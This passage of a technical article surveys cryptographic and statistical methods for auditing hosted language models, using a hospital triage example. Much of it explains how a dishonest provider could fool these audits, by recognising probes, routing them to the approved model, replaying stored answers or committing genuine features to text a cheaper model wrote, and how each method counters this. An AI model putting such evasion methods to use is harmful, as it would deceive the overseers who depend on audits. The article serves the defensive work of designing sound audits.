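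Fetching the answers takes little time or data. For a 128 KiB table, each retrieval took about 1 millisecond and 8 KiB of data in the researchers' tests, not counting the setup. For an 8 GiB table, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. A table of 100,000 urgency ratings needs less than 40 kilobytes, so 200 retrievals would take well under a second. Running the model takes far more computation, because the provider has to answer 100,000 questions instead of 200.

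### How much harder does cheating become?

Godinot and colleagues designed the method for fairness audits, which compare two groups' approval rates. Let d be the gap between the rates and ε the largest gap allowed. If the provider knows which decisions the auditor will examine, it must change at least (|d| − ε) · n_min of them to pass, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit.

If the provider doesn't know, it has to reduce the gap across the whole candidate set. It also needs a safety margin in case the auditor happens to draw an unfavorable sample. The researchers prove that the provider passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it changes

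m = (|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) · N_min

answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set.

Suppose the auditor examines 4,000 decisions out of 20,000 candidates, with both sets split equally between two groups. The model's gap is 0.11 and the limit is 0.10. A provider that knows the audit set can pass by changing 20 answers, or 0.5% of the set. If it doesn't know the set and wants a 95% chance of passing, the formula gives 762 changes, or 3.8% of the candidates.

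Changing more answers makes the provider easier to catch, provided that the auditor already knows some of the true ones. Godinot and colleagues call these test cases canaries. The auditor can collect them beforehand, for instance through the provider's public API. With k canaries, the chance that the provider has altered at least one is

1 − (1 − q · m/N)ᵏ,

where N is the number of candidates and q is the chance that the provider fails to recognize a canary. (If the provider knows the audit set, the size of that set replaces N.) In the example, 50 unrecognized canaries would catch the provider 22% of the time if it knew the audit set and 86% of the time if it didn't.

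The 762 changes are enough to pass, but the provider may not need that many. With only 100 changes, it would bring the gap down to exactly 0.10 and pass about half the time. Those changes are again 0.5% of the answers, so the canaries would be no more likely to catch the provider than before. The added protection depends on the provider wanting to pass reliably, so a provider willing to gamble faces less of it.

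The researchers applied their formulas to decision-tree models trained on three datasets, covering credit defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech. They simulated a provider trying to hide half of its model's bias. The initial gap was largest for race in the reoffending data. In that case, hiding the audit set raised the number of changed answers from 39 to 156, and the calculated chance of detection with 50 canaries rose from 68% to 90%. In the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates, the chance of detection rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

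The chance of detection often roughly doubled, but this is partly due to the setup. In all seven cases, the number of changes under the oblivious audit is about enough to remove the gap entirely, so the comparison is between a provider that hides half its bias and one that hides all of it.

### From fairness to drift

A provider with a biased model has to falsify some of its answers to pass a fairness audit. In a drift check, a provider that has replaced the approved model can get passing answers from its saved copy of the old one. In June, it can run that copy on all 100,000 descriptions. Apart from noise, every answer the verifier fetches will then match the record, whichever 200 descriptions the verifier chose.

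Canaries could reveal this. Suppose the verifier sent some of the same descriptions through the hospital's ordinary account in June. It can compare those live answers with the ones it fetches, and about 7% should differ if the modified model is serving the hospital. However, noise makes about 1% differ even when the provider is honest, so the verifier needs roughly as many canaries as it would need probes in an ordinary audit. The canaries also have to look like real requests, and the verifier has to send them before the provider sees the candidate list, because afterwards the provider can check each incoming request against it.

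PIR is more useful for recording the baseline. In January, the provider could run the approved model on 100,000 descriptions while the verifier secretly fetched the ratings for the 2,400 probes in its bank. The provider would learn that every probe is among the 100,000, but not which ones. It could still save all 100,000 ratings and replay them whenever a request matches. Nurses' free-text notes vary too much for the list to cover most of them, so the provider would mostly be replaying ratings to the verifier. If the list did cover most notes, replaying the saved ratings would give most patients the approved model's answers.

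Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that a strategic provider can still manipulate its answers because it knows the candidate set. They suggest that a stronger audit would run the committed model on private inputs, which would require many more resources.

### Running the audit inside secure hardware

With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the verifier doesn't have to show the provider any list. Schnabl and colleagues use AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, and their audit has five main steps:

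1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the enclave holds the private key that decrypts it.
2. The hardware signs a statement containing the public key and a measurement of the software image. The provider and the auditor check the signature and compare the measurement with that of the published image.
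3. The provider encrypts its model with a key that it shares only with the enclave. The auditor does the same with its test code and data.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the model and the test code from tampering with the rest of the software.
5. The enclave releases a single overall result, along with a signed statement that ties it to hashes of the model, code and data. Both go into a public log.

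The enclave hides the probes from the provider and the weights from the auditor. It can also check the auditor's earlier commitment. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarks, notes that an enclave can receive a commitment together with the data that opens it, so no zero-knowledge proof is needed. The hospital's verifier could give the enclave its probes, recorded answers and salts. The enclave would recompute the published root, run the model and report only the number of flips. The public could then trust the comparison without the verifier revealing any probes. No source here reports testing this combination.

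Schnabl and colleagues tested their prototype on Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The accuracy below is for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
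| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it required a larger machine, which roughly doubled the cost. Most of the total slowdown came from running the model without a GPU. At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives a factor of 21.7, which matches the cost without an enclave. An audit with 200 probes and 50 tokens per probe would take about an hour and a half and cost less than a dollar.

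The 4-bit weights are a bigger problem for a drift check, because compression changes some answers. The enclave can compress the model itself and sign a statement that the 4-bit copy came from the original, but a baseline recorded from that copy would still not be a reliable record of a 16-bit model's behavior.

Newer hardware largely removes this limit. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) ran Mistral-7B and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B on a single GPU with these protections on. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured seven production models on an eight-GPU machine, but tested only speed, not whether the protection withstands an attacker. Attestation for multi-GPU machines is still incomplete. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer can verify that each GPU is in its protected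 mode, but not which software controls the connections between GPUs or how those connections are configured.

The verifier also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. In the prototype, this is Amazon, which also runs the cloud service. Researchers have broken several kinds of TEE, for example by interfering with memory or sending malicious interrupts. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several vendors, so that people can choose which result to trust. This makes a false result less likely to go unnoticed, but it puts the probes and weights at greater risk, because one broken TEE is enough to leak them.

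Even a perfect enclave tests only the model that the provider loads into it. If the hash is the same in June as in January, the weights are the same, and running the probes again adds little. A changed hash shows that the weights are different, perhaps because the provider has fine-tuned or compressed the model, and the probes then help show how much the answers have changed.

### Running the model on encrypted probes

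PIR uses encrypted arithmetic to look up an answer, while fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) uses it to run the whole model. The provider therefore never needs to see the probe. A neural network mostly computes weighted sums, which can be calculated on encrypted inputs. For example, if the verifier encrypts 3 and 4, a provider with the weights 2 and 5 can calculate an encrypted 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26 without learning the inputs or the result. The verifier then decrypts the result.

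Language models also need operations that this kind of encryption can't perform directly, such as exponentials and division. The software replaces them with polynomials, which use only addition and multiplication. It can multiply an encrypted number only a limited number of times before it has to refresh the number, a slow step called bootstrapping.

The time needed for encrypted inference has fallen quickly. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, processed an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens in 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100. Two months later, You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, did the same in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times are for a single pass over the prompt, which is enough to produce a one-token urgency rating. Each further token would need more encrypted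 computation.

At the faster speed, 200 probes of this length would take about 84 minutes, and recording the whole bank of 2,400 would take about 17 hours. That is slow for a customer waiting for an answer, but feasible for an audit.

Encrypted computation is approximate. You et al. found a relative error of 0.00035 in the model's final internal values, which is small but could change the answer to a probe whose top two ratings are nearly tied. The verifier should therefore record the baseline with the same encrypted method it will use in June.

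The provider keeps almost all of the weights to itself. The exception in Fan and colleagues' system is the embedding table, which the client needs to turn each token into a list of numbers before encrypting it.

Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows the protocol. The encryption hides the prompt but doesn't prove which model processed it, so a dishonest provider could use a cheaper model. A hidden-probe audit can check for this by comparing the model's answers with the recorded ones. The provider can't read the probe or the model's answer, so it can't replace a wrong rating with the recorded one.

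However, the provider can still see that the request is encrypted. Ordinary customers send plain text, so the provider could run the approved model on every encrypted request and the cheaper one on everything else. PIR and enclaves also keep the provider from saving or studying the probes, but they reveal the audit in the same way if the provider uses them only for audits.

### Splitting a probe between two servers

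Secret sharing is faster than FHE but needs at least two servers. To share the number 42, the verifier could send 75 to one server and 67 to the other. The shares add up to 142, whose last two digits are 42. Each share looks random on its own. If both servers triple their shares and keep the last two digits, they get 25 and 1. These add up to 26, which matches the last two digits of 3 × 42 = 126. The servers can therefore do much of the model's arithmetic separately, but they have to exchange messages for the rest.

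*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) makes those operations more efficient. On BERT and GPT-style models, it was 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA, a leading system of this kind, and sent 9% to 16% less data while answering. Its security proof assumes that both servers follow the protocol and don't pool their shares.

If the provider ran both servers, it could add the shares together and read the probe, so an independent organization would have to run the second one. Ma and colleagues assume by default that the model is public, in which case it doesn't matter whether that organization sees the weights. For a private model, the provider would have to secret-share the weights too, which their method allows.

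### Putting probes inside real requests

A provider can't give encrypted audit requests special treatment if real requests are encrypted too. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), Pal, Zahran and colleagues at the AI company Ritual show that a user who already hides a prompt from the provider can check the model with little overhead by adding a tiny probe to the same prompt.

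The user picks a sequence of three tokens, called sentinels, from a public collection and inserts them at random positions in the prompt. A trusted party has already recorded the model's raw scores for every sequence in the collection. The user also changes the attention mask, which controls which tokens can influence one another, so that the sentinels affect only each other and don't alter the answer to the real prompt. The provider runs the model on the hidden prompt and returns the scores for every position. The user compares the sentinels' scores with those on record by adding up the absolute differences.

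The differences between honest and altered models were large. The first row below shows the greatest distance from an unchanged model, and the other rows show the smallest distance across 50,000 sequences.

| Change | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None, but different batch sizes | 4.08 | 10.91 |
| One step of fine-tuning | 471 | 1,090 |
| Slight simplification of the weight matrices | 833 | 7,223 |
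| 8-bit weights | 3,499 | 8,746 |

Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold of 15 to 20. These tests varied the batch size but not the type of hardware, and encryption adds its own errors, so a verifier would have to measure the noise again under real conditions.

With a prompt of 100 tokens, there are about 177,000 ways to place the three sentinels, so a provider is unlikely to guess all three positions and run the right model on those tokens alone. But if the prompt is hidden in a way that keeps its tokens separate, as secret sharing does, the provider can skip some of them. A provider that drops one token at random will avoid all three sentinels 97% of the time. This saves very little work, but it can corrupt the answer without failing the check.

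The researchers' second protocol addresses this by adding one of 100 possible noise patterns to the real tokens. A small program then identifies the pattern from the model's final internal values at each position, with about 99% accuracy. A provider that skipped a token would have to guess the pattern, with a 1% chance of success. But if the program's errors were independent across 128 positions, an honest provider would fail 72% of the time under a rule that requires every position to match. A practical version would have to allow some mismatches.

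The second protocol took 22 seconds to produce one token with Llama-2-7B when it used SIGMA to hide the prompt, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM, which produces zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof remains sound whatever the provider does, while the faster method relies on statistics and fails if all the servers collude.

Both protocols assume that the weights are public, so they don't directly fit the hospital's private model. They also require the provider to accept hidden prompts from ordinary users. At 22 seconds per token, few hospitals would want to send every request this way.

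### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the provider learns | What the verifier learns | Whom the verifier must trust | Largest model demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIR (Godinot and colleagues) | The candidate set, but not the selection | The answers it fetches | Nobody for secrecy, but the provider may store false answers | Decision-tree models |
| TEE (Schnabl and colleagues) | The published result | The result and hashes of the files | The hardware vendor | 8 billion parameters in an audit; 30 billion in a speed test on one GPU |
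| FHE (Fan and colleagues; You and colleagues) | The length and timing of each request | The model's outputs and the embedding table | Nobody for secrecy, but the provider may run another model | 8 billion parameters, 128-token prompts |
| Secret sharing (Pal and colleagues) | The length and timing of each request | The model's outputs; the weights are already public | At least one server operator not to collude | 7 billion parameters |

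"Nobody" here means no particular company or person. PIR and FHE still depend on secure encryption and correct verifier software.

For a private model like the hospital's, a TEE with a GPU is the most practical way to record the baseline, as long as both sides trust the vendor. If they don't, FHE can record it for an 8-billion-parameter model in less than a day. PIR needs by far the fewest resources, but it gives the provider a list that contains every probe.

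## Tying the audited answers to the model that users get

Suppose the June audit finds two flips in 200, the average for an unchanged model. The verifier can reasonably conclude that the approved model, or something very close to it, answered the probes. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that the same model rated the hospital's patients that month, because the provider's software can choose a different model for each request.

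In partial substitution, a fraction ε of requests goes to another model and the approved model answers the rest. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, note that the choice of model may depend on the prompt, the customer's service tier, how busy the system is, or how much a request looks like part of an audit. If the choice is random, probes go to the other model as often as patients' requests do, and a large enough audit will detect the substitution. Selective routing is harder to detect because the provider sends suspected probes to the approved model, so ε can be zero for probes and 100% for patients' requests.

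### When a quarter of requests go elsewhere

In the hospital example, the approved model flips 1% of answers and the modified model flips 7%. If the provider diverts a random fraction ε of all requests to the modified model, the expected flip rate is

(1 − ε) × 1% + ε × 7% = 1% + ε × 6%.

If the provider diverts a quarter of requests, the flip rate is 2.5%, or five flips in 200 probes on average. The provider fails only if there are seven or more flips, so one audit catches it about 24% of the time. The verifier would need roughly 1,600 probes, two-thirds of its bank, to reduce both error rates to about 1%.

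The provider in the earlier example that recognized three-quarters of the probes also averaged five flips, although it gave every patient the modified model. An auditor can't use the flip count to distinguish this provider from one that diverts only a quarter of its patients to the modified model.

For very small fractions, the probes may miss the other model altogether. *CertClaim* proves that if the provider routes each of N audit requests independently, no test with a false alarm rate of α can have a detection power above

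α + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

The last term is the chance that the approved model answers every request in the audit, leaving nothing to detect. At ε = 0.8%, the share of requests misrouted when Anthropic's 2025 routing error began, this happens in 20% of audits with 200 probes, so even an ideal test would catch only about 80% of such cases. Counting flips would do far worse, because the average number of flips would rise only from 2 to 2.1.

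### Looking for answers the approved model almost never gives

Partial substitution is easier to detect when the approved model rarely produces the same suspicious answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses this in a test called IRIS. Like Bruckner's protocol, IRIS relies on patterns in each model's responses to requests for random output, in this case digits, coin flips or short strings.

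Before the audit, the auditor collects labeled answers from the approved model and from likely substitutes. The auditor then trains a classifier on 179 features of the text, such as how often each symbol appears and how long the runs of repeated symbols are. The classifier estimates the probability that an answer came from the approved model. If that probability is low enough, the answer counts as a "tell".

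Let a be the share of the approved model's answers that are tells, and q the share for the substitute. The expected share in a mixed service is (1 − ε)a + εq. If the auditor observes a share f, it can estimate the diverted fraction as

ε ≈ (f − a)/(q − a).

For example, if tells make up 2% of the approved model's answers, 42% of the substitute's and 12% of the live service's, the estimate is 0.10/0.40, or 25%.

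If the approved model almost never produces a tell, a single one is strong evidence of diversion. The chance of seeing at least one in m answers is 1 − (1 − εq)ᵐ. With q = 50%, the auditor needs 23 answers for a 95% chance when a quarter of requests are diverted (ε = 1/4), and 47 when an eighth are (ε = 1/8). Halving ε roughly doubles the number of answers needed. But if the approved model also produces tells fairly often, the auditor has to detect a small change in their frequency, and halving ε roughly quadruples the number needed.

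Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on 17 models available through OpenRouter, mixing real answers from pairs of models to simulate partial substitution. When 30% of the answers came from the substitute, IRIS detected it with 80 queries 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. Its estimates of ε were typically within about four percentage points of the true value. When they left the substitute out of the auditor's library, the average detection rate fell only to 78%.

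These averages exclude 54 of the 272 pairs because the models in them were too hard to tell apart. Many were close relatives, such as models within the GPT-4 or Qwen3 families. This omission is serious for the hospital, because a cost-cutting provider may well choose a smaller relative of the approved model. Results were better in separate tests on six Qwen3 models that the researchers ran themselves, where 32 queries gave an AUC of 0.995 with 20% of answers diverted.

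Zhang and colleagues also report that reaching an AUC of 0.95 on the median pair takes about 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries when the diverted share is 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, respectively. These figures don't describe an audit with a fixed false alarm rate. The version of IRIS that achieved 85% needs about four times as many queries each time ε halves.

### Estimating the share without measuring detection

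Miao and colleagues designed their test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The auditor uses five simple prompts, such as a request to pick a letter, number or color from a list. It stores 1,000 answers to each prompt from a trusted source, then collects 50 answers to each from the relay, for a total of 250 requests per audit.

A chi-squared test compares the answer frequencies for each question and gives a p-value pⱼ. The auditor combines the five p-values as

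T = (1/5) Σⱼ tan[π(1/2 − pⱼ)].

A small p-value produces a very large term, so one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is about 0.005. This weighting also helps if the relay recognizes some of the questions and answers only those with the genuine model.

The researchers tested all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. For the four advertised models they examined more closely, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. These results are for relays that replaced the model on every request, and the paper gives no detection rates for relays that replace it on only some requests.

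In simulations, the auditor estimates the share of diverted requests by trying each known substitute with each value of ε and picking the combination that best explains the answers. When half the requests were diverted, the typical error was about six percentage points with 50 answers per question and three points with 200. The simulated relay diverted requests at random. A real relay could treat audit requests differently, and the estimate would then describe only the audited traffic.

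The test also gave frequent false alarms for GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models after some minor changes in settings, such as a neutral system prompt, even though the relay was still serving the right model.

### Allowing for authorized changes

*CertClaim* addresses this problem for coding agents, whose providers may legitimately change the reasoning mode, system prompt or sampling settings. The auditor records a baseline for every authorized configuration and rejects the service only if no single configuration fits all the evidence. When the researchers checked honest services claiming to use Qwen3.5-27B against only the default configuration's baseline, they wrongly rejected 68.6% of them. Checking against all nine authorized configurations reduced this to 1.4%.

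One batch of the audit contains three coding tasks, each in two versions, plus questions asked outside the coding sessions. The results below cover models with public weights, where the provider diverted whole sessions, and commercial models, where it diverted individual calls.

| Method | Size of audit | Share diverted | Detection power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital flip count | 200 probes | 25% | 24% |
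| IRIS (Zhang and colleagues) | 80 queries | 30% | 85% on average, without the hardest pairs |
| *CertClaim* | One batch | 50% | 88.3–100% |
| *CertClaim* | Four batches | 50% | 100% |
| *CertClaim* | One batch | 25% of sessions or 30% of calls | 70.8–100% |
| *CertClaim* | Four batches | 25% of sessions or 30% of calls | 86.7–100% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the models, substitutes and false alarm rates differ. The target false alarm rate for CertClaim was 5%, while the hospital's limit gives 0.4%.

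CertClaim detects diverted traffic mainly through the separate questions. Across these tests, the coding sessions alone caught 36.3% of cases, the separate questions alone 86.1%, and the two together 90.5%. But the separate questions arrive without the tools that normally accompany a coding request, so a provider can learn to recognize them.

It may also recognize the coding sessions. A simple text classifier trained on ten leaked audits identified at least 99.6% of sessions built from artificial tasks, while wrongly flagging 1% of other requests. When the auditor instead used real software issues from the same projects that other users' requests came from, the classifier identified at most 1.1% of the sessions, about the same as guessing.

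If a provider still recognizes every probe, the verifier needs evidence that the provider must produce before learning which requests someone will check.

### SVIP: a record of the model's internal activity

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early way to link each reply to a model. Along with the reply, the provider returns about 4 KB of data derived from the numbers that the model's last layer produces as it reads the prompt. A separate organization has trained a small network to predict a label from this data, and the network predicts the label well only if the data came from the right model.

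The correct label depends on the prompt and on a secret that the user holds. The provider receives only an encoded form of the secret, which it needs to prepare the data. The user calculates the correct label, compares it with the network's prediction, and accepts the reply if the two are close enough. If the label depended only on the prompt, a provider could calculate it and fabricate matching data without running any language model. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time.

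Sun and colleagues tested the protocol on five open models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. It wrongly rejected 3.0% to 4.4% of honest replies and wrongly accepted at most 2.4% of replies from smaller models. Each check took under 0.01 seconds. Combining about 30 checks brought both error rates close to zero.

A provider that collects enough data under one secret can train a converter that makes a smaller model's data look genuine, so the user has to change secrets regularly. For Llama-2-13B, the researchers found that such attacks worked less than half the time with up to 400 prompts.

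The data also describes only how the model processed the prompt, not how it generated the answer. A provider could run the approved model once on the prompt and generate the reply with a model that needs less compute, which could save much of the computation when answers are long.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes another weakness. If the verifier requests the data after receiving the answer, the provider can run the approved model only when the data is requested. In tests of a version of SVIP modified to work this way, all 11 dishonest providers passed. The criticism doesn't apply to Sun and colleagues' original design, in which the data comes with every reply.

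### Committing before the verifier asks

The newer protocol requires the provider to commit to the internal data when it answers. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, most of them zero. At one agreed layer, the provider keeps the 32 strongest features for each token. It commits to them with a Merkle tree that also covers hashes of the prompt and the answer, and later reveals the features at positions the verifier picks at random. The verifier compares these with reference values from the approved model.

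The reference values come from 96 public test prompts. For each feature j of test prompt i, the verifier has a normal value μᵢⱼ and a measure of its usual variation σᵢⱼ, based on runs with different numerical formats and software. If the provider reveals the value fⱼ, the score for that prompt is

zᵢ = (1/32) Σⱼ |fⱼ − μᵢⱼ|/σᵢⱼ.

A feature that is normally 2.0 and varies by 0.1 adds 1 to the sum if the revealed value is 2.1, and 10 if it is 3.0. A missing feature counts as zero and adds 20. The verifier averages the scores over the test prompts it uses and rejects the session if the result exceeds a fixed threshold. For the model Qwen3-1.7B, the threshold was 1.509, the highest score in 112 honest runs. With so few runs, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.6%.

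The researchers tested 17 substitutes for three approved models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Some substitutes came from the same family as the approved model and some from other families. Others were fine-tuned to imitate the approved model's features. The verifier rejected all 17, including the 11 that had passed the modified SVIP test. The most successful imitation scored 4.19, which is 2.8 times the threshold. The researchers also calculated the lowest score a provider could get by inventing features without running the approved model. On Qwen3-1.7B it was 44.24, about 29 times the threshold.

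Creating the commitment added 18.5% to the model's running time when the server handled one request at a time, but at most 2.1% when it handled 32 together. Each audited request needs 224 bytes of extra data.

The commitment still doesn't prove that the approved model wrote the answer. A provider can let a cheaper model write it, run the approved model over the same text, and commit to the resulting features. The provider passes because those features are genuine. In the researchers' setup, this took 97% as long as honest service, which left little reason to cheat. However, they tested only one system. The saving could be larger elsewhere, because a model can usually process a finished text faster than it can write one. A provider could also do this because it prefers the other model for reasons unrelated to cost.

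The provider can also still route requests selectively if the text of a request reveals that it is part of an audit. It can answer that request honestly, commit to honest features, and use another model for everyone else. This is easier because the 96 test prompts are public, and the paper leaves secret or changing prompts to future work. Hiding the prompts better would help, but checking requests that real users have already made is a more direct solution.

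### Proving a random sample of answers

*IMMACULATE* uses commitments that also cover the answer. As in South and colleagues' proposal, the provider proves only a few replies and doesn't know in advance which ones.

With each reply, the provider sends a commitment to the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens and to the random numbers used to choose among them. Storing this information takes about 1 KB per token, even for the largest open models. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for a proof only after the reply arrives.

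The proof has to establish that the committed scores and random numbers lead to the text the user received, and that the scores are close to those of the approved model. To check how close the scores are, a program runs the approved model at full precision, forces it to choose the same tokens, and measures the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities at each step. Without the forced choices, a single different token could make the rest of the two answers impossible to compare.

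For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at only 0.017% of steps when the provider served the model normally with 16-bit weights. This share rose to 1.7% with 8-bit weights and to 11% when Llama 3 8B wrote the answers. The auditor flags a reply if the distance exceeds the limit at too many steps.

Across four models and three sets of questions, this rule caught 1.3% to 10.3% of individual 8-bit replies and 42% to 99% of replies from smaller models. The researchers used a statistical model of rare events to estimate a false alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 replies, because they had only a few thousand honest replies and the rule flagged none of them.

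### How many answers to check

A test that catches only 1.3% of bad replies can still be useful, because a provider that cheats regularly gives the auditor many chances. If the provider diverts a fraction ε of requests and the test catches a diverted reply with probability d, each checked reply exposes it with probability εd. All N checked replies pass with probability (1 − εd)ᴺ. To keep this below η, the auditor needs

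N = ln η / ln(1 − εd).

In *IMMACULATE*'s example, ε is 10%, d is 1% and η is 5%, so the auditor needs about 3,000 replies. This number doesn't depend on how many requests the service handles, so auditing adds only a tiny fraction to the workload of a company that answers billions of requests a day.

A hospital has far fewer requests, so the share it checks matters more. Suppose it sends 10,000 a month and checks each one with probability s. A diverted request exposes the provider only if the hospital checks it and the test catches it, which has a probability of sd. If the provider diverts C requests, the detection power is therefore

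1 − (1 − sd)ᶜ.

The table uses the lowest detection rates from the experiments, 42% for a smaller model and 1.3% for 8-bit weights. It assumes that a single flagged reply is enough to fail the provider.

| Share checked | Proofs per month | 2,500 requests to a smaller model | 2,500 requests to an 8-bit version | 100 requests to a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | 65% | 3% | 4% |
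| 1% | about 100 | over 99.9% | 28% | 34% |
| 10% | about 1,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | 99% |

Checking 1% of requests is therefore enough to catch a provider that sends a quarter of them to a much smaller model. The hospital would have to check around 10% to detect 8-bit weights reliably, or to notice a provider that diverts only one request in 100.

The researchers suggest tolerating a few flags to protect honest providers. With 3,000 checks a day, their auditor rejects a provider only after four flags. An honest provider would have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of failing on any given day. A provider that cheats on 10% of requests would have at least a 30% chance of failing each day and would almost certainly fail within a month.

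The auditor's requests still have to look like other people's, but the hospital can avoid this problem by checking requests its nurses have already made. Its software would store every reply and commitment and, after the replies arrive, randomly choose which to check. The provider would have no separate test questions to recognize. Because the checks involve patients' data, the hospital would need to run them itself or choose an auditor that is allowed to see that data.

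The published design also assumes that the provider won't spend extra computation to deceive the auditor. Its prototype checks replies by rerunning the model inside a TEE on CPUs, rather than by producing a zero-knowledge proof. The rerun takes 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference on a GPU, so a reply that normally takes one second would need roughly 7 to 15 minutes to check. Normal service slows by no more than about 1%, because the provider only has to store and commit to the scores.

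### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the maker of the TEE, but it still requires heavy computation. In 2024, Sun and colleagues reported that zkLLM took 803 seconds to generate one proof for Llama-2-13B and about four seconds to check it. The more recent zkLLMPoT estimate for a model of that size is 131 seconds, but the setups differ, so the gap isn't an exact measure of improvement.

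Using the zkLLMPoT estimates as a rough guide, the hospital could budget as follows for proofs of one-token urgency ratings:

| Proofs per month | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7–10 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 100 | 1.1–1.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 11–16 hours | 36 hours |

At these speeds, monthly spot checks are practical for models with up to about 13 billion parameters, but proving every answer before a nurse sees it is too slow, even for the smaller models. For much larger models, rerunning sampled answers in a TEE is currently more realistic, as *IMMACULATE* did with a 70-billion-parameter model.

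The verifier has to allow for small differences between the live model and the rounded copy that the proof covers. A valid proof about the committed weights also does not necessarily show that the provider did as much computation as it advertised.

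## Repeating the audit without wearing out the probes

The hospital's verifier plans to audit the triage model every month. Each audit gives the provider information that could help it pass the next one. Auditing twelve times a year instead of once also raises both the chance of catching a modified model and the chance of accusing an honest provider.

### What the provider learns from an audit

An ordinary audit leaves 200 probes in the provider's logs. The provider may not know at first which requests were the probes, but it can identify them with certainty if the verifier later opens its commitment.

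A provider can also learn to recognize unused probes from used ones, as happened with the leaked audits in *CertClaim*'s tests. If the verifier wrote all 2,400 probes from one template, the provider might recognize most of the bank after seeing the first 200.

The audit result also leaks some information about the secret probes. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026), a design for proving to bank regulators that a lending model meets fairness limits, measures this leakage in bits. A pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit about the secret data behind it, so ten checks per quarter reveal at most 40 bits a year. Publishing the measured value reveals more. In the hospital example, a provider that passes and sees its flip count learns which of seven values (0 to 6) it got, which reveals up to 2.8 bits. It could change the model slightly each month, watch the count, and keep only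 the changes that don't raise it.

### How a known probe let a half-wrong result pass

In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) measured how much protection a check loses when its probe is public. They wanted readers to be able to verify hardware benchmarks, including the results of matrix multiplication, the main calculation in neural networks. Suppose a chip returns C as the product of A and B. The checker picks a random list of numbers x and compares A(Bx) with Cx, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

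For example, suppose the correct C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). With x = (1, 1), the checker expects the row totals 3 and 4. A false result with rows (0, 3) and (4, 0) has the same totals, so it passes. With x = (1, 2), the correct totals are 4 and 7, but the false result gives 6 and 4, so it fails.

If the benchmark's producer publishes the probe x in advance so that anyone can repeat the check, a dishonest producer can choose errors that cancel out for that x. Alpay and Başaran altered a result by 50% this way, and it passed. Without knowing x, a producer could have hidden errors of only about 0.1% on one of their chips at 16-bit precision. Comparing several devices didn't help either, because when the researchers put the same errors on four of them, all four passed and their results matched.

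The fix was to calculate the probe from a hash of the claimed result. Any change to the result then changes the probe, so the producer can't fit the errors to the probe in advance. The new check rejected the false result on all four devices.

### Secret probes or fresh ones

Unlike a matrix product, which exists before anyone checks it, a language model's answer exists only after someone asks a question. Fresh probes therefore require the provider to commit to its weights first, as in commit-sample-prove. A public random value drawn after the commitment, such as a lottery result, can determine the questions, so nobody has to keep them secret beforehand.

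However, the verifier has no recorded January answers for fresh probes, so someone must still be able to run the approved model, and the provider must prove that the new answers come from the committed weights. Without that proof, the provider could recognize the public questions and answer them with the approved model. Secret probes need only the recorded answers and an ordinary account, but they stop working once the provider can recognize them. They suit the hospital's monthly check, while fresh probes suit an occasional audit in which the provider cooperates.

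The person who draws fresh probes can also cheat. Uddin and colleagues point out that a regulator could watch a series of public random values and start the audit when one favors a particular bank. They propose publishing the audit dates in advance. The bank would also commit to its full dataset before the draw, so that it can't remove awkward cases. These are proposals, and the experiments used a fixed, published string instead.

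### How quickly the bank runs out

If the provider sees the queries, the safest rule is to use each probe once. The hospital's probe bank lasts twelve audits under this rule.

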